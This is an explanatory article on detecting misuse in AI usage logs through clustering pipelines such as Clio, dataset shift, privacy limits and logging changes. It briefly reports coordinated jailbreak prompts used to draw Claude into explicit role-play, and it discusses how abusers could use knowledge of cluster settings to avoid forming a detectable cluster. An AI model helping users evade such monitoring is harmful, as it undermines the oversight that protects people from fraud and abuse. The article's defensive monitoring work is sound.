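# Finding misuse categories in AI usage logs while the product and its logging change

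## What usage logs record and what can change in them

A usage log is the stored record of what users asked a deployed AI system and what the system did. Providers of AI assistants analyse their logs to learn what people use the products for and to find misuse, meaning use that breaks the provider's rules or causes harm. One method groups similar conversations with an algorithm and passes the worrying groups to human reviewers. If a group has grown since last month, users may be doing more of that activity, different users may have arrived, or the logging software may have changed. Statisticians call such changes dataset shift, and have mostly studied them with spam filters or hospital scanners in mind rather than chatbots.

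### What a log holds

Each row of a log is a record. The records in WildChat, a public collection of about a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, are a fair example. Each contains the user's prompt, the model's response, an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and request headers with a time stamp. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) used the anonymised address to identify users. This is imprecise, since a whole office can share one address and a commuter can use three in a day.

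Process mining reconstructs business processes, such as the handling of an online order, from their logs. According to *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (Sato, de Freitas and colleagues, 2021), this requires at least a case identifier, an activity and a time stamp. The closest equivalent to a case in an AI log is a session, which comprises all the records from one continuous piece of use. Without a session identifier, forty calls that a coding agent makes to fix one bug are hard to tell from forty separate pieces of use.

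A record may be a conversation, a message or a single call by an agent, depending on the surface (the product through which people reach the model, such as a chat page, a coding agent or a programming interface). The choice of unit affects every count. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), an audit of chat logs donated by users, analyzed 1,242,109 user messages individually, so a single conversation could fall into several categories. Counting messages also gives more weight to users who send more of them. For misuse, prevalence, the share of sessions that belong to a category, is usually more useful.

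What the log lacks is a field for the user's purpose. Somebody, or some model, has to infer it from the text.

### Why look for categories nobody has listed

The obvious way to infer a record's category is to write a taxonomy, a list of defined categories, and sort every record into it. *Urania* (2025), a paper on private summaries of chat logs, reports that the WildChat team did roughly this by defining a set of common categories and prompting language models to classify the conversations. Other groups have worked without predefined categories.

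A taxonomy covers only the uses its writers thought of. If people start using an assistant for a kind of fraud that no definition covers, their sessions are counted under "business correspondence" or "other", and the fraud doesn't show up in the totals. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) call such unanticipated uses "unknown unknowns" in *Clio*. The usual remedy is to cluster the data without predefined categories and have people review the clusters.

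Reviewers can't look at everything, but comparing groups over time is an easy way to find hints about where to send them. For example, a group may be new since last month or may have doubled in size. A faulty comparison can waste reviewers' time on a false hint, or miss a real one and let the fraud continue.

### Embeddings, clusters and k-means

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text. The model that produces it is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. For example, "How do I whittle a spoon?" and "carving a wooden ladle, step by step" share almost no words but should get similar lists. The individual numbers have no meaning on their own, but the distance between two lists indicates how similar the texts are, provided the same model produced both. A provider that switches embedding models therefore can't directly compare new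 embeddings with old ones.

A cluster is a group of records that an algorithm places together because their embeddings are close. It becomes a misuse category only after a reviewer confirms it and someone writes down what belongs in it. Clusters and categories often don't match. Phishing letters and genuine bank notices read much alike and may share a cluster, while phishing in Portuguese and phishing by text message may be in different ones.

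*Urania* describes k-means as one of the most popular formulations of clustering. *CanaryBench* (2026), a test for privacy leaks in cluster summaries, cites the classic papers by MacQueen (1967) and Lloyd (1982). The analyst picks a number k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns every record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances from records to their centres, but the algorithm can stop before finding the best solution.

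Every record must go into one of k clusters, and k stays fixed at the number the analyst chose. If embeddings were single numbers, four records at 1, 2, 9 and 10 with k = 2 would form the clusters {1, 2} and {9, 10}. If two more records arrived at 30 and 31, the best solution with k still at 2 would be {1, 2, 9, 10} and {30, 31}. The two old clusters would merge even though the users behind them did nothing differently.

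### A model of the log

A simple formula keeps the possible causes apart:

p_t(x) = Σ_g w_t(g) Σ_c p_t(c|g) p(x|c,g,v_t)

- t is a period, say a month, and x is a record. p_t(x) is how often records like x turn up in that month. For simplicity, let each session leave one record.
- g is a group of users, and w_t(g) is the share of the month's sessions that comes from that group.
- c is a category of use, harmless or not, and p_t(c|g) is the share of the group's sessions that fall into it.
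- v_t is the version of the product, the logging and the pipeline, the last being the chain of steps that turns raw records into labelled clusters. p(x|c,g,v_t) is the chance that a session of category c from group g leaves the record x under that version.

Who the users are (w), what they do (p_t(c|g)), and how the system records it (v) can all change. The prevalence of a category is Σ_g w_t(g) p_t(c|g), which does not depend on v, but everything the provider observes does.

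These ideas come from earlier work. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Amos Storkey treats data as a mixture of sources whose proportions can vary while each source stays the same. He also treats the observed x as a transformation f(x0) of an unobserved x0, where f can also change. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) similarly separate a patient's anatomy from the scan, which they regard as an imperfect measurement of it.

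Some invented numbers show why the separation matters. Private individuals account for 90% of a provider's sessions and marketing firms for 10%. Bulk spam makes up 0.1% of the individuals' sessions and 2% of the firms', so its prevalence is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. The pipeline puts 40% of the spam sessions into one recognisable cluster and scatters the rest, so the cluster holds about 0.12% of all sessions. A month later it holds 0.27%. Any of these would do it:

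- Marketing firms now account for 30% of sessions. Everyone behaves as before, and prevalence is 0.67%.
- The mix of users stays put, but spam has climbed from 2% to 5.8% of the firms' sessions. Prevalence is again 0.67%.
- Only the pipeline is different. It now gathers 92% of the spam sessions into the cluster, and prevalence is still 0.29%.

The size of the cluster can't show which of these happened. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) write in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that the general task "is impossible" without assumptions about how the joint distribution of records and labels changes. In their example, a pneumonia detector flags 0.1% of patients in autumn and 5% in January, and they start with labelled X-rays from the earlier period. A provider looking for a category that nobody had defined last month has no labels for it. But the provider knows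 when it changed its own software and often knows something about its users, which is more information than p_t(x) alone provides.

In real logs, v_t and p_t(c|g) can change on the same day. A release that adds file uploads, for example, changes both the records and what people can do. Releases also often reach users in stages, and then no single v_t applies to the whole month. Sato and colleagues describe the same overlap in business processes, where the old and new versions run side by side for a while and one case can contain events from both.

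The assumption most likely to fail first is that the last term depends on time only through v_t.

This assumes that people engaged in a given kind of use keep writing the same way. Spammers who learn which phrases trigger a filter will change their wording. Castro and colleagues call the medical counterpart manifestation shift, in which a disease shows itself differently in the body, and they hold that nobody can correct for it without strong assumptions about how it changes.

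### Five kinds of change

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in training and testing. For a usage log, training and testing correspond to an earlier month and a later month, the input is the record x, and the label is the category c. The joint distribution can be factored as p(c|x)p(x) or p(x|c)p(c), and several of the named shifts differ only in which factor changes.

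Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(c|x) stays the same. For example, a new programming language becomes popular, and the log contains more code written in it. A reviewer would still put any given record in the same category as before.

Under label shift, p(c) changes and p(x|c) does not. For example, phishing requests rise from 1% to 4% of sessions in tax season, but they read the same as before. Suppose a request for a message in which a bank asks customers to confirm their details appears in 20% of phishing sessions and in 0.2% of all others, where the purpose might be staff training. At 1% prevalence, about half of such requests are phishing. At 4%, about four in five are. The change in p(c) has therefore changed p(c|x) for the same text. Covariate shift requires p(c|x) to stay fixed, so an analyst generally can't assume both label shift and covariate shift.

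Concept drift is a change in the relation between a record's content, x, and its correct category, c. Suppose a provider changes its rules before an election so that imitating a candidate counts as misuse. Users send the same texts as the week before, but some of them now belong in a different category. The rule change alters p(c|x), while p(x) can stay the same. Clustering the records would not reveal this change.

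Measurement change means that the same use is recorded differently because f changes in x = f(x0), or v_t in the formula. For example, a log that used to keep only the user's first message now keeps the whole exchange. Hospitals have had this problem when replacing their electronic record systems. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* recommends reviewing how variables map onto the new system before the switch, and monitoring a model's inputs and outputs for statistical changes afterward.

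Population-mix change means that w_t(g) moves while each group goes on behaving, and writing, as before. A university buys access for its students, and students go from a tenth of sessions to a third. It is tempting to file this under label shift, because the overall share of each category usually changes too. But the typical record within a category is itself an average over groups:

p_t(x|c) = Σ_g p_t(g|c) p(x|c,g,v_t)

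If students and marketing firms word their spam differently, a new mix of users changes what spam looks like overall, and the label-shift assumption fails even though no individual changed. Groups of users in WildChat differ a lot. Seegmiller and Preum compared sets of English prompts using MAUVE, which scores the overlap between two bodies of text and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Sets from different periods averaged 0.54, and sets from different places averaged 0.05.

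Whether to assume covariate shift or label shift for misuse depends partly on what a category stands for. Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only where the input causes the label, and label shift only where the label causes the input. Their example of the first is credit card fraud, where the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Their example of the second is diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. Misuse of an AI system resembles both. Castro and colleagues offer a test for images, which is that the image causes the label if editing the image could have changed the label. Similarly, editing a chat transcript could change a reviewer's verdict on it but not what the user intended. So label shift is the more natural starting point when the category stands for the user's intention, and covariate shift when it stands for a reviewer's judgment of the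 text.

### Where the vocabulary conflicts

Most of these changes have several names.

| Kind of change | Names in other works |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift | roughly, population shift in Castro and colleagues |
| Label shift | prior probability shift in Storkey and in Moreno-Torres and colleagues; target shift in Lipton and colleagues; prevalence shift in Castro and colleagues |
| Concept drift | concept shift in Moreno-Torres and colleagues; roughly, annotation shift in Castro and colleagues |
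| Measurement change | domain shift in Storkey; acquisition shift in Castro and colleagues |
| Population-mix change | source component shift in Storkey |

Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2022) add another term, "measurement shift", in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*. Label shift has the most stable definition. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) gives the same definition as Lipton and colleagues, in slightly different notation.

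The worse problem is that one term can have several meanings. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) formally defines concept drift as any change in the joint distribution between two points in time, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call dataset shift. It calls a change in p(c|x) "real concept drift", and the phishing season above fits that definition even though no rule changed. It uses "virtual drift" for a change in p(x), after listing four earlier interpretations of the term. In process mining, concept drift means that a business process changed while someone was analysing it.

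"Covariate shift" is also used inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defines it as a change in p(y|x), which must stay fixed under most other definitions. They also found "population drift" used as a synonym, and *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift in deployed machine learning medical diagnostics* still uses it that way. Gama and colleagues list population drift as a separate type, a change in the population that supplies future samples. Their example is a news site whose new editor writes in a different style, which in a chat log would be closer to a change in wording than a change in users.

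Seegmiller and Preum use "covariate shift" for all differences in prompts over time, between user groups and between regions. Their measures of shift compare only the texts, without labels, so they can show that p(x) changed but not that p(c|x) stayed the same. For methods in this literature, the equation is a better guide than the name to what the method assumes about a log.

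## How conversations are clustered to find misuse

Clio is the best-documented system for clustering chat logs, and Anthropic's December 2024 paper on it is still the fullest account of how such a pipeline works. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) chose Clio for an outside privacy test because other providers with similar platforms hadn't published details such as their prompts.

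### From transcripts to named clusters

Clio starts from a sample of conversations, which Tamkin and colleagues drew in one of two ways. Sampling conversations directly gives each one the same chance of being included. Sampling the model's replies and then keeping one copy of each conversation favours long conversations, since one with forty replies has forty chances to be included. An analyst can also narrow the sample with a screener, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku) that answers a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

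The same small model then reads each transcript and answers a set of questions about it. Tamkin and colleagues call the answers facets. They include the languages used, a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the content is, and a summary of what the user asked for. (A few facets, like the number of turns, need no model.) The prompt calls for an English summary of at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns, and includes the instruction to "assume neither good nor bad faith".

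The embedding model receives only the summary, which it turns into 768 numbers, so the clusters depend heavily on what the summary says. A sixty-turn chat in Japanese about a broken dishwasher and a one-line English question about another dishwasher should end up close together, because both are summarized as an English sentence about fixing a dishwasher. The clusters depend just as much on the question the analyst asks about each conversation. If the analyst asks about the user's prompting style instead of the topic, the one-line dishwasher question may end up close to a programmer's short request.

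K-means then groups the embeddings. The number of clusters, k, depends on the size of the dataset and can reach many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues tried other methods and found that k-means works "surprisingly well", even though types of conversation usually blend into one another. They don't disclose the values of k they use, because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster in Clio.

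Suppose k-means puts m sessions in a cluster with n others, and the averages of the two groups are a distance d apart. Giving the m sessions their own centre lowers the sum of squared distances by d²·mn/(m + n). When m is much smaller than n, this is roughly m·d², so a small group has to be far from the other sessions to get its own centre.

In an invented example, one cluster contains 20 phishing requests and 380 ordinary business emails, and the averages of the two groups are 0.6 apart. Splitting them reduces the total squared distance to cluster centres, which k-means tries to minimise, by 0.36 × 20 × 380/400, or about 6.8. Another cluster contains 400 recipe requests, half sweet and half savoury, with averages 0.4 apart. Splitting those reduces the total by 0.16 × 200 × 200/400 = 16. With only one extra centre, k-means does better to split the recipes. A higher k will eventually give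 the phishing requests their own cluster, but somebody then has to look through many more clusters about recipes.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centre, so that the name can reflect how the cluster differs from its neighbours. The prompt gives "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as an example of a good name and "Help with homework" as one that is too general.

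Thousands of cluster names are too many to read or to fit into one prompt. Clio embeds the names and descriptions, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Sonnet propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Sonnet then merges the duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent, and renames the parents to suit their contents. Clio repeats this until the top level is small enough. In a hierarchy with L levels, n_base base clusters and n_top top categories, each level is (n_top/n_base)^(1/(L−1)) times the size of the one below. For example, a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 base clusters and 10 top categories has about 100 categories in its middle level.

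Analysts browse the resulting clusters as a map or a tree, which they can colour by size, growth rate or safety score. If a cluster looks suspicious, a few designated members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team can read the conversations behind it. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone based on a cluster.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for reading and summarising the transcripts and six cents for building the hierarchy. The estimate assumes 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per conversation. Reading the same number of coding-agent sessions, at 100,000 tokens each, would cost about $2,500 at the same prices.

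### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues checked the steps by hand. Of 200 summaries, half of them from conversations that safety systems had flagged, 96% were accurate. The main error was leaving out part of a long conversation that covered several topics, and the model tended to keep the more harmful part. This helps in finding misuse but makes the logged conversations look more harmful than they are. They also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

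Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole pipeline on conversations whose topics they knew. They listed 20 broad topics, and Claude invented narrower ones and wrote 19,476 transcripts in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered these without seeing the topics. The model then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics, which put 94% of the transcripts under the right topic, against 5% for random guessing. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. It fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 transcripts covering 18 harmful topics. They attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlap between topics, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

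The 94% result is good evidence that the clusters seldom mix broad topics, but much weaker evidence that Clio would discover a new kind of misuse. Each topic had about a thousand transcripts, or 5% of the data, whereas a new fraud might account for one session in ten thousand. The model also had the list of right answers when it assigned the clusters. Claude models wrote the transcripts, summarised them and sorted the clusters, so these transcripts were probably easier to cluster than real traffic. When Clio generated the top-level categories itself, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

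In another comparison, Tamkin and colleagues used 500,000 real conversations and Anthropic's existing classifiers, which are models that flag known kinds of harmful conversations. They found a correlation of 0.71 between a cluster's average concern score and the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The square of that correlation is about 0.5, so either measure accounts for roughly half the variation in the other.

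The useful clusters were those where the classifiers and the concern score disagreed. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes. They also flagged job seekers' CVs, questions about network programming, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, which had low concern scores. Tamkin and colleagues treat the concern score as correct, citing its rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores on the same 200 conversations. That agreement is imperfect, so some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the concern score.

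### The misuse Clio found

In late September 2024, Tamkin and colleagues found a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. Clio had grouped requests from many accounts for search keywords on a single topic into a large cluster. No single conversation broke the rules, but the rules prohibit coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic prohibits this. It doesn't generally remove an account for a single violation, but it removed these because they were acting together. Clio also showed a large amount of traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

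A classifier that reads one conversation at a time is unlikely to catch cases like the keyword spam, because the evidence is the similarity between accounts. Searching for repeated strings would also have missed several of these attempts, since their formats varied. But in each case the cluster was only a lead, and establishing misuse required investigating the accounts. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters proved harmless, so it's hard to judge how much review is needed to find misuse this way.

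Anthropic has also run Clio around particular events. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Anthropic had already tested for the risks it could think of. After the launch, it looked for other risks by clustering a large sample of conversations where Claude used a computer. The results helped Anthropic refine its safety measures and act against some accounts.

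Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic used the screener to pick out conversations about politics and voting, then clustered them. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Others led to further runs, limited manual reading and, in some cases, removal of accounts. Anthropic was looking for unknown risks, but most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited.

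### Why safety work lifts the minimum cluster size

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, four layers protect users' privacy. The summaries are meant to leave out private details, and so are the cluster descriptions. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then removes any cluster description that might identify a person or a small organisation. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that each insight must represent "a meaningful diversity of users". In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw transcripts, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

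For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit. If one person runs 400 sessions of the same scam from a single account, the sessions form a clear cluster, but a research run discards it because only one account is behind it. The audit is also a problem because a description that names the firm a scammer is impersonating would be a privacy failure in a research release, but investigators need that name. Staff can also trace the results of safety runs back to individual accounts, which they must do to ban anyone.

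Safety runs can expose innocent users. Three people with the same rare illness might form a cluster too small to appear in any research run, but in a safety run staff could see it and find out whose accounts they were. The main remaining protection is that Anthropic lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results. Safety runs also include some traffic from Anthropic's API, which the published research leaves out.

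People disagree about how private the output is, even with all four layers on. Annamalai and colleagues ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 public chats mixed with invented medical conversations. When the copy used Claude models, an attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom could name the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an informed guess without Clio's output. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the attack produced an answer for only 2% of patients, but all of those answers were correct.

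Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London couldn't identify users from a set of released clusters in the two weeks it had. It calls an attack like the one in *CLIOPATRA* possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. Annamalai and colleagues, who described that attack, don't think the Imperial audit rules it out. The Imperial team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. The higher minimum will leave outsiders with even less information about rare activity.

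*Urania* replaces these rules of thumb with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how far any one conversation can affect the output. For any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible outputs E, the pipeline M must satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

where δ is a small allowance and a smaller ε means more privacy. To achieve this, the pipeline adds noise to the clustering and to the cluster sizes, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. It describes the rest using only keywords from a prepared list of about 200. A new kind of fraud can therefore show up in a description only if suitable words made it onto the list.

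The loss of detail is severe. At the weakest privacy setting, with ε = 10 for the clustering step, the pipeline produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of the topics that a simplified, non-private copy of Clio found. At the strongest, with ε = 2, it produced about 300 clusters and covered 8%. The privacy guarantee weakens as e^ε grows, from about 7 at ε = 2 to about 22,000 at ε = 10, so even a setting that guarantees very little privacy lost more than a quarter of the topics. Going from ε = 10 to ε = 8 cut the number of clusters by 11% but coverage by 36%. *Urania* suggests that the noise may systematically remove certain types of conversation, though its tests can't identify which. Small topics are probably lost most, which would make new misuse harder to find because it usually starts small.

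The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user, so someone with 400 conversations gets much weaker protection. *Urania* leaves user-level privacy as an open problem. Solving it would help ordinary users but not investigators, because the output would hardly depend on any one account and so couldn't expose a lone scammer.

### What a clean result is worth

Clio needs a pattern across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues say it is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Removing the minimum cluster sizes doesn't change this, because a single conversation has nothing to cluster with.

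Clio also can't observe intent, so if a user gives a false reason for a request, the summary will probably repeat it. A user can split a harmful task into innocent pieces and give them to different providers' models, so that no single provider's log contains the whole task.

A run that finds no misuse doesn't prove there was none. The summariser may have missed some slang, k-means may have grouped the relevant sessions with business emails, or the users may have disguised what they were doing.

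The opposite error is also common. In its 2026 appendix, Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". One reason is the wording of the prompts, in which clusters clearly describing harmful behaviour "are slightly preferred". Another is that Claude tends to name a problem when asked for one. If it must answer "what did the assistant do wrong?" for every conversation, it finds a fault in each one and labels correct advice given without hedging as "overconfidence". Anthropic advises researchers to allow "nothing notable" as an answer, or to filter the conversations with a separate classifier first. It also notes that the 3% error rate applies to clusters by topic. The 2024 paper didn't validate facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotions.

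Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. One topic can be split across several clusters if the model words its summaries differently, and clusters too small to release may be merged with unrelated ones. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, though Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters to show what each category contains.

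### Sorting conversations into a fixed taxonomy

Several large studies of AI use have used fixed categories from the start. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT (Chatterji and colleagues) classified messages by topic, user intent, and whether they were for work. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) had a language model apply the same scheme to 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat. The scheme has 24 categories, including translation, computer programming, and cooking and recipes, in seven topic groups. Because the definitions were the same, they could subtract OpenAI's worldwide percentages from the Australian ones, which wouldn't be possible with two separate sets of clusters.

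None of the 24 categories is for misuse, which is reasonable for a study of everyday use. A request for a phishing email would probably count as "personal writing or communication".

Some researchers derive the categories from the data. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Suri and colleagues (2024) identified 25 high-level categories in 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. In TnT-LLM (Wan and colleagues, 2024), also from Microsoft, a language model drafts a taxonomy from samples of the text and then labels records with it. Deriving categories from data relies less on researchers' imagination, but it can only produce categories for what appears in the sample.

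A small sample can easily miss rare kinds of misuse. For their study of local topics, Ma and colleagues read 100 conversations that mentioned Australian matters, wrote ten labels such as housing and immigration, and had a model apply them to the rest. This is a sensible way to find the main topics, but it would work poorly for misuse. A category that makes up 1% of conversations has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not appearing in a random sample of 100. For a category that makes up 0.1%, the chance is about 90%.

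A taxonomy can also miss an important behaviour even when every record fits one of its categories. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted all 13,873 observed actions into MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. But the catalogue has no entry for using an AI agent to link the stages of an attack and make decisions on its own, the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous accounts.

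The operator of one espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 of the catalogue's techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. The "other" category would have been empty in this case, so watching it for growth isn't a sufficient safeguard. Guru and colleagues could describe what was missing because they had investigated how the operation worked as well as counting its techniques.

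*Principal Trait Analysis* (Ikram, McNicohls and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed categories for how people work with AI quickly become outdated as the tools improve. Its pipeline resembles Clio's. A language model notes up to five things about the user's behaviour in each session, k-means groups the notes, a model names the groups, and near-duplicates are merged. But another model then scores every session from 1 to 5 on every resulting trait, so a session can count towards several traits, while Clio puts each session in one cluster.

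They studied students and programmers, not abusers, but the same method would work for misuse. Clustering produces candidate categories, a person confirms and defines them, and a classifier counts the sessions in each. The main drawback is cost, because the method makes a separate model call to check each session for each category. Checking a million sessions for 50 categories would take 50 million calls.

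### What changed in 2025 and 2026

People outside Anthropic now use Clio too. In spring 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. None of the studies was about misuse, but some of their clusters described it. Anthropic let the researchers see most of these clusters but withheld or edited those that described how users got around its safeguards, which made up less than 5% of the categories in each study. It also passes such findings to its Safeguards team, so research on other subjects now produces leads on misuse.

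Outsiders still can't use this to follow a category over time, because each study draws its own sample from its own period. They also can't read the conversations, so those in the pilot first tested their questions on WildChat, where the text is public. Because of dataset shift, some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

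Anthropic's threat reports give less detail about method. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include fraud, surveillance and influence operations. It presents the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical, so they can't show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds misuse through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. The page doesn't list clustering separately, but it may well be one of the detection tools.

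The records have also changed since the accuracy tests of 2024, which used chats. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A two-sentence summary that is adequate for a recipe request could easily leave out the most important step in hours of an agent's work inside someone's network. The 94% accuracy found in the 2024 tests may therefore not hold for agent sessions.

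Parts of the pipeline have also gone out of date. Annamalai and colleagues had to use a newer model in their copy of Clio because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available. Tamkin and colleagues had said from the start that they planned to keep updating to the latest models. The table lists the parts of the 2024 design that a provider could replace.

| Stage | Component in the 2024 design | What a replacement would alter |
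|---|---|---|
| Sampling and screening | Sampling rule; Claude 3 Haiku and its yes-or-no question | Which conversations enter the run |
| Formatting | Program that standardises transcripts | How tool calls, images and system prompts reach the summariser |
| Facets and summaries | Claude 3 Haiku and its prompts | The text that all later stages use, and the concern scores |
| Embedding | all-mpnet-base-v2 | The distances between summaries |
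| Clustering | k-means and the choice of k | The boundaries of clusters, and how small a group can be and still get its own |
| Naming | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its prompt | The names and descriptions, including how alarming they sound |
| Hierarchy | all-mpnet-base-v2, k-means and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The broader category that each cluster falls under |
| Privacy filter (research runs only) | Minimum sizes; Claude 3.5 Sonnet as auditor | Which clusters analysts can see |
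| Human review | Reviewers and the usage policy | Which clusters count as misuse |

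## Making records comparable across product and logging changes

A product release can change the log itself, whereas replacing the summariser or embedding model changes how the provider reads it. Suppose a company adds a coding agent alongside its chat page. The agent may store one record per call, while the chat page stores one per conversation. The engineers may also rename a field, store something different under the same name, or save only a tenth of the agent's calls because there are so many. Even if the people who wrote fake invoices last month carry on exactly as before, their share of the log will change.

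### One session, ten records

Suppose a provider logs 100,000 chats in a month, each as one record, and 500 of them are fraud. The share is 0.50%. The provider then releases an agent. The next month also has 100,000 sessions, but 20,000 of them are agent sessions, each logged as ten records, so the log now holds 80,000 + 200,000 = 280,000 records. There are again 500 fraud conversations, all on the chat page, but they now make up 500/280,000, or 0.18%, of records. Fraud appears to have fallen by almost two thirds. Grouping the records by session gives 500/100,000, or 0.50%, as before.

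The size of the error depends on how many records a fraud session leaves compared with other sessions. Let π be the prevalence by session, r_c the average number of records in a session of category c, and r the average over all sessions. Then

share of records = π · r_c / r

In the example, r is 2.8 and r_c is 1. If the 500 fraudsters had all moved to the agent, r_c would be 10, and fraud would appear to rise to 1.8%. This optimistically assumes that a classifier can recognise the fraud in all ten records. A call that opens a spreadsheet looks the same whether the invoices in it are real or fake. If the classifier can recognise the fraud in only one call in ten, the measured share falls back to 0.18%.

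This kind of error is fairly easy to spot. Everything that stays in chat shrinks by the same factor, so requests for recipes and poems fall by 64% in the same month as fraud does. If the fraudsters had really left, recipe requests would have stayed about the same. It's worth checking a few harmless categories before investigating a drop in misuse.

The extra records also distort clustering. K-means minimizes the sum of squared distances between records and their cluster centres, so separating two kinds of agent session lowers that sum ten times as much when each session has ten records instead of one. With k fixed, the algorithm therefore places more centres among agent calls, separating edits to test files from edits to configuration files, for example, and a small group of phishing chats can lose the centre it had. Sampling makes this worse, because 100,000 records drawn at random from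 the new log would include only about 179 of the 500 fraud conversations, all of which were in last month's run.

### How coding left the chat page

The Economic Index, Anthropic's public series of reports on what people use Claude for, has gone through most of these changes. The reports sort usage into tasks from O*NET, a US government catalogue of the work done in each occupation. *Economic primitives*, the January 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026), describes two samples of a million records each. A record from Claude.ai, the chat product, is a whole conversation, while a record from the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, is a single prompt and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange.

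Chat conversations and API records are hard to compare because an API record may contain only part of a task. Claude, acting as the classifier, rated 67% of the chat conversations successful but only 49% of the API records. It estimated that a person working alone would need 3.1 hours for the average chat task and 1.7 hours for the average API task. Anthropic suggests that chat users may succeed more often because they can clarify and correct as they go. But a fragment of a long task will also tend to look shorter than the whole, and a call from the middle of a session can look unfinished because the rest is in other records.

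The next report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026), found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. It attributes the drop partly to coding work moving from the chat page to the API, where the coding agent Claude Code now accounts for a large share of the sampled traffic. A small move would have been enough to cause the whole drop. If six of every hundred conversations had moved, all of them in top-ten tasks, and nothing else had changed, the share would have gone from 24/100 to 18/94, which is 19%. The report also names other causes, including less coursework and more casual users, so the number that moved was probably smaller.

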